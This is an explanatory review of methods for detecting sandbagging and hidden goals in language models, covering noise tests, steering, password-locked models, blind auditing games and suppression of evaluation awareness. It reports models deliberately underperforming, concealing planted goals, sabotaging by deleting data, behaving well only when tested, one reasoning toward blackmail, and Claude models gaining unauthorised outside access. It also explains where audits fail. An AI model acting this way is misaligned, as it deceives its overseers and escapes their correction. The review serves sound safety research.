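Qwen's scores rose far above chance, so the noise must have uncovered real ability. Llama's average on WMDP rose to 1.7 times its score before the noise, but only reached the level of guessing. Random answers are probably not the whole explanation, because the five trials had a standard deviation of 17 points, and guessing on a few hundred questions would give nearly the same score every time. Some of the noisy copies must have scored much better than chance and others much worse.

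With noise added, GPT-OSS-20B got worse on two of the three benchmarks, as an honest model would. It had scored nearly 50% even when told to sandbag, so it was probably still trying on many of the questions, and the formula suggests that noise could only lower its score on those. A model that holds back a little may therefore be harder to detect with noise than one that holds back completely.

Another way to rule out random answers is to use questions without answer options, because guessing then scores close to zero. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 350 school arithmetic problems. The sandbagging model's score rose with only some of the ten noise draws. With some draws, a small amount of noise made the score worse and a larger amount of the same noise made it better.

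The project also found that the model had underperformed most often by skipping the working and guessing a number, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy in the noisy versions was closely related to how often they started with the answer, so much of the gain seems to have come from the model doing its working again. The model did recover ability, but this may not depend on disrupting a secret intention, since an honest model that skipped its working out of habit might improve in the same way.

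### Honest models that get better

The noise test depends on an honest model's score falling when noise is added, which is no longer a safe prediction for large models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 noisy versions each of ordinary Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights. They used noise of strength 0.001, well inside the range that Tice and colleagues used. A substantial share of the large models' noisy versions did better than the original at reasoning tasks, compared with hardly any of the small models'.

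Gan and Isola argue that training on varied material leaves a large model surrounded by slightly different models, each better at some particular task. They attribute part of the gain to better reasoning and part to better formatting of the answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) disputes their explanation. It reports the same gains, and sometimes larger ones, from perturbing only the model's scores for possible next words, with the weights unchanged. It attributes the gains to producing varied outputs, keeping the versions that do best on a validation set, and combining their answers.

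The gains matter more to a tester than the dispute, because they look like a sandbagging model's response whichever explanation is right. Luck in choosing the best version doesn't fully explain them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search through 300 noisy versions of each of 18 models. The 20 versions that scored best on one set of arithmetic problems were then tested on a different set. For 12 of the 18 models, the search still found versions that beat the original on the second set.

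So the sign table's row for honest models should probably read "usually down, sometimes up", which overlaps with the row for sandbagging. Direction alone therefore can't identify sandbagging, and the tester also needs a threshold for how large a rise counts as evidence of it. *Neural Thickets* also suggests that a threshold set on small models would give more false alarms on large ones.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found the same overlap on harder tasks, where noise often raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. Noise could not distinguish sandbagging from under-elicitation, in which a model scores below its real ability because the test fails to draw that ability out.

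Testing noisy copies on several tasks might also help distinguish a model that is holding back from an honest one that improves by luck. Gan and Isola found that noise which improved a model on one task tended to harm it on others, so an honest model's lucky improvement should usually be confined to one task. If a model is holding back on several tasks by the same means, noise that disrupts this should raise its scores on all of them. A tester could therefore find the best noisy copy on one task and see whether it also improves on the others. Better formatting could also raise scores on every task, so the tester would have to check for that separately.

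### Locks that noise does not open

Noise is much less effective at revealing withheld ability in password-locked models than in models that have only been told to underperform. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) added noise to eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. The noise closed between 0 and 3% of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked versions of Mistral, which scored about 16% under noise. Starting each model's answer with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly raised the scores to 57% and 50%, so the ability was there and not deeply hidden.

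This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that password-locked models did respond to noise. The different measures may explain part of the discrepancy. For Qwen3-8B, noise closed 3% of a 90-point gap, a gain of 2.7 percentage points. If the locked model had scored 5% without noise, the ratio of its score with noise to its score without would be 1.54, higher than for any standard model in Tice and colleagues' main table. So the ratio can reveal a lock even when noise recovers little of the withheld ability. But the gain rounds to zero for six of the eleven models. The models also came from different training runs, and some locks may be harder to break than others.

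Le and colleagues' experiments suggest why a lock can be so sturdy. A model's activations at any point in its calculation are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension for each number. They found a direction in this space that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state lies at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. When they moved the model gradually from the locked state to the unlocked one, its accuracy stayed low at first and then rose steeply about 61% of the way across, at roughly +31, so small shifts left the model locked.

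A random push is a poor way to get through such a gate. The space has about 1,500 dimensions, so only about a fortieth of a random push's length lies along any one of them. Moving the 59 units from −28 to +31 would take a random push of about 2,300 units, and half of all pushes would go the wrong way. Much smaller pushes would wreck the rest of the calculation. This picture is rough, because noise in the weights doesn't push the activations in a purely random direction, but it fits the near-zero gains.

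*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* makes a similar point about abilities in general. Random noise finds an improvement only if a wide range of changes to the weights would produce it, and for the three behaviours with the narrowest range, the search found no improved version of any model. Noise is therefore best at detecting fragile sandbagging, which many different changes would break. If a model doesn't respond to noise, that is only weak evidence that it has no sturdier kind.

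### Noise that makes models reveal secrets

Researchers have also added noise to a model's activations instead of its weights, hoping to make it reveal information it was withholding. In one experiment, they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked it questions such as what would explain its odd behaviour. The model revealed the goal in 0.1 to 0.2% of its answers without noise and in about 0.7% with the most effective noise they tried.

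That is roughly a fivefold increase, but the disclosures are still rare. At a rate of 0.7%, a tester would need about 330 answers for a 90% chance of seeing one. The tester would then have to recognise it among the many strange and untrue things that noise also makes models say. This was much easier for the researchers because they already knew the goal. To judge how strongly a confession suggests a hidden goal, one would also have to count how often a noisy model without a hidden goal confesses to having one.

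The researchers considered the result weak but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from it. They had trained the model not to reveal information about its goal, so its silence may have been more of a reflex than a decision. Drunk people keep their reflexes but lose some of their ability to reason carefully. If noise affects models in the same way, it should work better on a model that has to reason about what to conceal as it answers.

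*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports no significant benefit from this kind of noise. An auditor used answers from three models, each with noise added to one layer (one of the successive stages of a model's calculation), to try to discover what they were concealing. The researchers tuned both the choice of layer and the strength of the noise. Making the models choose their words more randomly helped slightly. One model, which was concealing the user's gender, sometimes used gender-related words when its answers became less coherent, and these gave the auditor a weak clue.

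In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of noise depended on the kind of task. Researchers told the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. With noise, it gave many more right answers when it had to answer at once, but only moderately more when it could reason step by step. A long answer gives the noise more chances to cause an error, and the model often did not follow the instruction to do badly once it began to reason. A model may also detect that someone has interfered with it, as *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports.

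### Replacing noise with a targeted change

Several studies from 2026 change the part of the model's computation that seems to make it withhold an ability, instead of adding random noise. Their main aim is to recover the ability, but they are also relevant to whether a tester can predict how a sandbagging model will respond.

Niyigaba and colleagues first compared a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, under an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt. They linked the pairs of heads whose activity varied most closely together, then sorted the heads into groups. Under the sandbagging prompt, the heads had fewer links within their own groups in all 16 comparisons, though these covered four models with four ways of forming the groups, so they are closer to four independent cases. The share of possible links fell by between 0.31 and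 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points, sometimes upwards. On the two models where they tried it, telling the model to refuse or to answer at random also made less difference than sandbagging.

They then silenced the heads that had lost the most links. Mistral-24B's sandbagging score on MMLU rose from 24% to 53%, whereas silencing randomly chosen heads gave a score of 22%. Across all the models, honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. The two expected responses are easier to tell apart than they are with noise, because the sandbagging score rises and the honest score barely changes.

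The hard part is choosing the heads. Niyigaba and colleagues chose them by comparing honest and sandbagging behaviour in the same model, but a tester with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether either prompt produces honest behaviour. For the password-locked models, they started the answer on the model's behalf and used the resulting behaviour in place of honest behaviour. This partly avoids the problem, but it works only if starting the answer already partly unlocks the model.

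Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, come closest to deriving the response from a mechanism. In their account, early layers encode the intention to sandbag along one direction in the activations, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. Correcting that direction should work only at a layer between these two stages, because later layers restore the intention if the tester corrects it too early, and the answer is already determined if the correction comes too late.

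A correction at a single layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, across models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). It failed at every layer in models with a more elaborate lock, which rewrites the activations at many layers, one after another. The account predicts this failure too, because these models have no layer where the intention is complete but the answer is still undecided. A tester could apply the correction at each layer in turn and check that it works only in the predicted range of layers, which is a more demanding test than looking for a rise in the score.

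Le and colleagues also tried to detect sandbagging without changing the model, by measuring where its activations lay along the direction that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. A direction found with school science questions identified sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. But when they applied a direction from one kind of sandbagging to another, such as from prompted models to password-locked ones, the average AUROC was 0.42, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the measurement ranked the cases in exactly the wrong order. To know which end of the direction indicates sandbagging, the tester needs examples of honest and sandbagging behaviour produced by the same mechanism, though two to five of each were enough to find the direction.

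## Testing the probes on models with planted faults

A predicted response is only a hypothesis until someone calibrates the probe on models already known to be faulty or healthy. Tests on faulty models measure how often the probe detects the fault, and tests on healthy ones measure how often it raises a false alarm.

The likelihood ratio of a positive result depends heavily on which healthy models the tester chooses for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is positive for 80 of 100 sandbagging models, 2 of 100 ordinary honest models and 40 of 100 honest models that score badly for some innocent reason. The ratio is 40 when the comparison is with the ordinary honest models, but only 2 when it is with the honest models that score badly. Testers mostly suspect sandbagging when a score is low, so the ratio of 2 is the relevant one.

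Some honest models look guilty even under direct questioning. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes putting 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging to models not trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B on six. Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made no false confessions, so a tester who had calibrated the questions on those three would have trusted the Llama models' confessions far too much.

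### Five models and a blind team

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which reports the blind test in which noise could not separate sandbagging from under-elicitation. A red team prepared five models. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know how the red team had made the models, then tried to work out which were sandbagging.

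Two models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The red team had trained Cedar to perform like a weaker model on many kinds of task, and Oak to do so only on hacking puzzles. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least ten percentage points, which showed that it still had the ability.

The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options before choosing one. Maple sometimes switched between languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded with 300 layers that did nothing, so it appeared to be a large model with the abilities of a small one.

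In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine the activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to each model that was not.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
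|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model honest would have got three right. (The estimates probably exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded going above 90%.)

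The blue team's mistake about Yew is the most instructive. Yew performs the same calculation as the original Llama-3.1-8B, which the team had as a reference model and knew to be honest. But they expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so they found its ordinary errors suspicious. An automated agent that read Baobab's answers made a similar mistake when it suggested that Baobab, which had scored 49.9% on a set of science questions, might have been aiming for 50%.

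Changing the prompt did little to show which models were sandbagging. The blue team tried 16 extra instructions, including prayers, threats and orders to do badly, and expected the sandbagging models to improve the most, but honest models often improved at least as much as Cedar. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model's response was a poor guide to how a healthy Maple or Baobab would respond. After the game, the researchers found that prompts were informative when they compared each model with the original from which the red team had made it, but an outside tester will rarely have that original.

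The blue team got better evidence from activation classifiers, small models they trained to recognise deception in another model's internal activity. The scores were high for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered the classifiers in Baobab and Oak. The team sensibly checked for this kind of failure by telling each model to underperform and looking at whether its deception score rose as its accuracy fell. Oak's score didn't rise, so they stopped relying on its classifier.

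Poorly chosen healthy cases undermined another reading, Maple's deception score. The score looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set.

The teams had also played an easier practice game, in which the honest models had no odd habits. The blue team raised no false alarms in that game, which would have given it a specificity of 100%, but its specificity in the first phase of the real game was zero.

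### What a positive noise test is worth

After the game, the researchers added noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, this time knowing which tasks each was sandbagging on. The improvement ratio (the best score with noise divided by the score without it) averaged 1.094 ± 0.116 on the sandbagged tasks and 1.038 ± 0.076 on tasks where the models were performing well (p = 0.018). In models that the researchers had merely told to sandbag, the ratio had typically been about 2.

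The paper does not define the ± figures, but given the reported p-value, they must be standard deviations, which measure how widely the individual ratios are spread. If they were standard errors, the difference of 0.056 between the averages would be less than half of its own standard error, and the p-value would be about 0.7.

So the two averages probably differ, but a tester with a single result needs to know how much the groups overlap. We assume the ratios in each group follow a bell curve, and count any ratio above 1.10 as positive.

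| | Sandbagged tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.094 | 1.038 |
| Standard deviation | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Distance from the average to 1.10, in standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Share above 1.10 | 48% | 21% |

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 48 / 21, or about 2.3, compared with 16 for a murmur that gets louder during the Valsalva strain. If the tester thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of sandbagging, a positive result raises it to about 20% and a negative result lowers it only to about 7%. Of 1,000 such tests, 100 would involve sandbagging and 48 of those would be positive, along with about 190 of the other 900.

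Raising the cut-off to 1.20 improves the likelihood ratio to about 11 on the same curves, which give 18% positives with sandbagging and 1.7% without. But the 1.7% depends on the far end of the curve for the other tasks, and that curve can't be quite right. It puts 31% of the results below 1, and an improvement ratio is never below 1. The real ratios must be bunched near 1 with a longer tail above, so the true figure is probably higher than 1.7%.

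Testing several tasks could help. Four positive results would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 28 (2.3⁴) if the errors on different tasks were independent. They probably aren't, because anything that makes an honest model underperform on one task may well affect it on others.

The healthy side of this comparison is also weak. It consists of Cedar and Oak performing well, so the 21% may not apply to an honest model with strange habits, such as Baobab.

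The choice of faulty models matters even more for the noise test. A tester who calibrated it only on models told to sandbag would have seen ratios of about 2 and might have set the cut-off at 1.5. Based on the bell curve for Cedar and Oak, fewer than one sandbagged task in a thousand would exceed that cut-off.

### Training on one correct answer

Once the blue team could train the models, they relied mainly on a different manoeuvre. For each kind of task, they found a question that the suspect model kept getting wrong and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, kept getting right. They trained the suspect on Claude's solution up to 64 times and kept the version that scored best on the whole task. They used only one solution because they expected it to release a hidden ability without teaching an honest model much.

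| Model | Task | Sandbagging on it? | Before | After | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Reasoning puzzles | Yes | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab | Science questions | No | 55% | 65% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning puzzles | No | 61% | 71% | – |
| Maple | Noughts and crosses | No | 5% | 59% | – |
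| Baobab | Noughts and crosses | No | 28% | 98% | – |

The training restored full performance in both sandbagging models and led the blue team to change their minds about Cedar. They ran out of time before trying it on the hacking puzzles, so the result for Oak came later. According to Niyigaba and colleagues, fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations was still the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability in November 2026.

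The training is less reliable for diagnosing sandbagging because honest models improve too. The gains at noughts and crosses are huge because the computer opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The blue team could have predicted before the test that a healthy model would improve greatly on that task.

The results look much better without noughts and crosses. The models gained between 17 and 36 points in the four cases where they were sandbagging by more than five points, and at most 10 points in the other 22 cases the paper reports. A cut-off of 15 points would have sorted all 26 correctly. But the four positive cases come from only two models, and it is easy to find a good cut-off after seeing the results. Even if the 22 negative cases were independent, the test could plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as about 13% and still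 have raised no false alarms among them.

The size of the gain can also mislead. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking puzzles, but less than half of that was ability it had been withholding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points, from 28% to 41%. The model that the red team had turned into Oak scored 56%, so about 15 more points probably made up for damage done by the red team's training. The remaining 8 points are close to the 6 that the original model gained from the same kind of demonstration.

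The researchers also trained each model on one task and tested it on another. A demonstration from the science questions raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. Demonstrations of other tasks did not raise Oak's score on the hacking puzzles, because Oak was sandbagging only on those puzzles. These results are harder to interpret because the honest reference model also improved across tasks. It gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles from a demonstration of a programming task, as much as from a demonstration of a reasoning puzzle.

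Earlier researchers had recovered hidden ability by training models to stop refusing requests. The blue team tried this too, but no model improved, and most scores fell. Sandbagging and honest models responded alike, so the method did not help with diagnosis either.

### Under-elicitation gives the same sign

Suppose two models can each solve 80% of a set of puzzles. One deliberately fails half of the puzzles it can solve. The other answers all of those puzzles correctly but gives half of the answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. Both score 40%, and training on one correct, readable answer might raise both to 80%, even though the second model was under-elicited and wasn't hiding any ability.

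This happened with Maple. When the blue team added an example of a won game of noughts and crosses to Maple's prompt, its score rose from 5% to 48%, and the team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. Part of the gain came from Maple formatting its moves correctly more often, and part probably came from copying the winning moves.

The noise test has the same problem. For each combination of model and task, the researchers compared the improvement ratio with how far the model scored below the original model the red team had made it from. The correlation was 0.74, and the relationship was much the same with and without the password. The test therefore seems to detect that a model is scoring below its potential, whatever the reason.

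The results suggest this sign table:

| Condition | Noise in the weights | Demonstration of the same task | Demonstration of another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging on many tasks | Up or no change | Up | Up |
| Sandbagging on one task | Up or no change | Up | No change |
| Under-elicitation | Up or no change | Up | Up or no change |
| Performing at full ability | Usually down, sometimes up | Little change | Little change |

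Under-elicitation shares a sign with both kinds of sandbagging in every column, so these probes can't reliably separate them. Repeating the tests would not help, just as repeating the bedside manoeuvres would not distinguish a leaking mitral valve from a hole between the ventricles. The tester needs another kind of evidence, such as the original model's scores or signs of deception in the activations.

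*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train a model on correct demonstrations before testing it for dangerous abilities. This can recover the model's full performance without their first having to work out why it was low. That is enough if they only want to know what the model can do. But if the model had been hiding an ability, they would also want to know that, because it might be deceiving them elsewhere.

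The treatment could also fail. A model might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and keep sandbagging afterwards. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no agreed correct answer to demonstrate. Developers could reward good work instead, but this would fail if the model never produced any.

### Larger blind audits

Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models made from Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, and others were subtle, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times without knowing its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

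The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It made the model continue passages of plain text instead of answering as an assistant, while a helper model supplied varied openings.

The researchers also tried to make the models more honest by steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. The success rate fell to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The steering itself often increased confession, which was the response expected from a model with a hidden fault.

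All 56 models had a planted fault, so the study measures sensitivity only. Anthropic ran a game in 2025 with the same limitation. Four teams investigated a single model with a hidden objective, and three of them found the objective, but the game included no healthy model and so could not measure false positives.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 of the same models for a more elaborate provocation. They trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate each suspect model's replies to everyday requests, then asked both models about hidden goals. They expected the copy to pick up the secret behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. As predicted, the copies confessed more often under the most direct prompt, in 65% of their answers on average, compared with 22% for the suspects.

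A blind auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read three answers from each model. It identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of its attempts with the copies and 38% with the suspects.

Prasanna and colleagues included a healthy case, a copy of a model with no planted behaviour. Its confessions matched 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. They matched the other two, seeking users' emotional attachment and promoting itself, 16.5% of the time, because a model pressed to name a goal often invents one of this kind. Copies that had these two behaviours confessed to them 97 to 100% of the time, so a confession to either one is about 6 times as likely from a model that has the behaviour as from the healthy copy (a likelihood ratio of about 6).

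Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign versions. One researcher, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours.

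| Audit | Faulty models identified | Healthy models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, first phase | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, second phase | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% of attempts | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of attempts | None included |

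The rates aren't directly comparable, because naming a secret behaviour is harder than deciding whether a model is a saboteur. The perfect score is also weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an auditor who caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it didn't show up in the averages because the benign versions also misbehaved fairly often. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have exposed all three in a comparison with the released Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better than the benign versions.

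### Can a planted fault stand for a natural one?

The main argument for planting faults is that researchers then know what is wrong with the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misbehaviour arises naturally, the truth is often unknown and other causes are hard to rule out. Testers need known cases to calculate a probe's sensitivity. They can also use a password to turn a planted fault on and off, and compare the same model in both states.

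Trying to plant a fault in a model doesn't guarantee that the model will have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes checking the smaller Qwen3-14B versions of 13 models from the AuditBench collection. To pass, a model had to show the intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen did. Seven passed, and the detection method under study worked on all of them. If a tester had counted the other six as faulty, some apparent misses might have occurred because the planting had failed.

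The bigger worry is that planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives reasons to expect either. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither had to reason about when to hold back. A model that sandbagged for its own purposes might have to reason about this, and a tester could catch it by reading that reasoning. But such a model might also resist attempts to draw out its ability, which a model trained to underperform by reflex would not do. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model, and the two games together used only ten models and one blue team, so the researchers do not offer general detection rates.

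Other evidence suggests that planted faults are unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes and found that the training had left recognisable marks on their activations. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave more diffuse marks. An activation classifier calibrated on planted faults could therefore be detecting recent narrow training rather than the fault itself. The red team partly guarded against this by giving two of the honest models special training too.

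How a fault is planted also affects the results. In AuditBench, success averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, though the 14 behaviours were the same. Tools that examined or altered activations helped the investigator with the easiest models but slightly hindered it with the models trained hardest not to confess. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites similar findings from interpretability research, where results depended strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

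A few researchers have tested detection on faults that nobody taught directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks while it was being trained for high scores. The method found the strongest anomaly on prompts that mentioned automated grading, which fits the fault. This is closer to a natural case, but it is only one model, trained in a setting that rewarded cheating.

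Real audits are less encouraging. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted its sensitivity. It pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic's methods had just exposed all three planted saboteurs, but those saboteurs were not trying to hide and their faults were far more serious.

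With noise, the average response had the same direction in models told to sandbag and in password-locked ones, with a ratio above 1 in both. But the average gain was about ten times larger in the models told to sandbag, so a cut-off is much harder to transfer between them than a direction. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on many kinds of planted model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble. A cautious tester could calculate a likelihood ratio for each kind and use the lowest.

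## Suppressing a model's sense that it is being tested

A model can pass an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, good results are weak evidence of how it will treat real users.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested. The fault is good behaviour that depends on this awareness, not the awareness itself. Anthropic tells its Claude models that they may say when they suspect a test but should behave the same way regardless, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

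Models do recognise tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo in its written reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave). Filtering the training material does not seem to prevent this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes a short training run in which awareness of being evaluated rose even though every example showing such awareness had been left out.

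A model that doesn't mention a test may have recognised it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often identify them without mentioning them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that later models will recognise tests better and mention them less.

### Three expected responses

To look for the fault, a tester suppresses the model's internal sense that it is in a test, runs the same scenarios again and compares the rates of misbehaviour. The expected responses are:

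| What is true of the model | Expected change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| It behaves well because it believes it is in a test | Up |
| Its behaviour does not depend on that belief | No change |
| It misbehaves because it believes nothing is real | Down |

("Belief" here means only something in the activations that affects what the model does.)

There is evidence for the first and third rows. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated made it take fewer covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It took more unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking exercise, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the solution.

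Misbehaviour of the third kind can cause harm because the model can be wrong about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

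If a model fits the first row in some scenarios and the third in others, the two responses could cancel out in the average. The tester should therefore look at each kind of misbehaviour separately.

### Subtracting the idea of a test

The tester first needs a direction in the model's activations that represents being in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how the company finds one. Researchers give the model pairs of prompts, one indicating that it is in a test and the other that it is not, and record its activations at every layer. At each layer,

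*v* = activations on the "test" prompt − activations on the "not a test" prompt.

They then run the audit while subtracting a multiple of *v* from the activations:

new activations = old activations − *s* × *v*.

Anthropic scaled the directions so that a strength *s* of 1 matched the average length of the activations in the model's middle layer. It used a strength of 0.1, which was about the highest possible before the model's output became garbled or otherwise strange.

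Subtracting a fixed amount can remove too little or too much of the model's belief that it is being tested. Suppose a typical real conversation lies at 0 along the direction, an obvious test lies at 10, and the steering subtracts 4. The obvious test is still at 6, so the model may still recognise it. A subtler test that started at 2 ends up at −2, further from "test" than a typical real conversation. The steered model's behaviour is therefore only a rough guide to how it behaves in deployment.

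The method has worked on a model known to have this kind of dependence. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are labels that specify what kind of data each part of a program handles, to its Python code during tests but not in deployment. Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. They had found the steering direction in the original model, before this training, so a tester may not need examples of the fault to find a direction that exposes it.

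Because type hints are harmless, the model did not need to recognise a malicious request to decide whether to add them, so losing that ability could not explain the change. But the experiment covered only one deliberately planted fault.

### Random directions as a control

Pushing a model's activations in any direction disturbs its calculations, and even a slight disturbance may make the model worse at detecting harmful requests. So the tester also has to push the activations equally hard in directions unrelated to tests, for comparison.

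In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 4% of scenarios without steering, 6% when the tester suppresses an unrelated direction, and 9% when the tester suppresses the test direction. Suppressing the test direction raises misbehaviour by five percentage points, but two probably come from the disturbance caused by steering itself. Only the other three are evidence that the model's sense of being tested affects its behaviour.

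Anthropic took its control directions from pairs of similar sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic calls these directions random, though they are not made of random numbers. They are probably a fairer comparison than random numbers would be, because a model has to represent whether a train is arriving or leaving, and a direction made of random numbers would have little overlap with the directions the model uses.

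Several controls are better than one, because a single control might have an unusually large or small effect. But even several controls measure only the general effect of steering, not whether suppressing the idea of a test also damages a closely related ability, such as spotting an attempt at manipulation.

### Results from Anthropic's models

Anthropic's main measure is an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model through simulated scenarios and an AI grader scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. For Opus 4.6, the company tried four directions. Two came from the prompts of Hua and colleagues, a third contrasted fiction with reality, and the fourth contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one simply having a conversation.

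Suppressing the fourth direction led to moderately more misbehaviour and made the model mention tests less often. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects on both measures. The results for those three are therefore poor evidence that behaviour doesn't depend on awareness, because suppressing those directions hardly reduced the awareness the model expressed.

Picking the most effective of four directions means the result could also be partly luck. If there had been five controls, and all nine directions had the same real effect, one of the four awareness directions would still have produced the largest rise 44% of the time. The size of the gap makes luck a somewhat less likely explanation, as does the fall in how often the model mentioned tests. Anthropic's error bars reflect only the variation between transcripts, so they don't account for the choice of directions.

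With the fourth direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions) rose most. Seeking power and deceiving users unprompted rose less.

Anthropic found almost no change in more specific tests. When the model had opportunities to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or use blackmail, its rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed. It also continued to refuse system-prompt instructions to mislead users, and it did not become more sycophantic.

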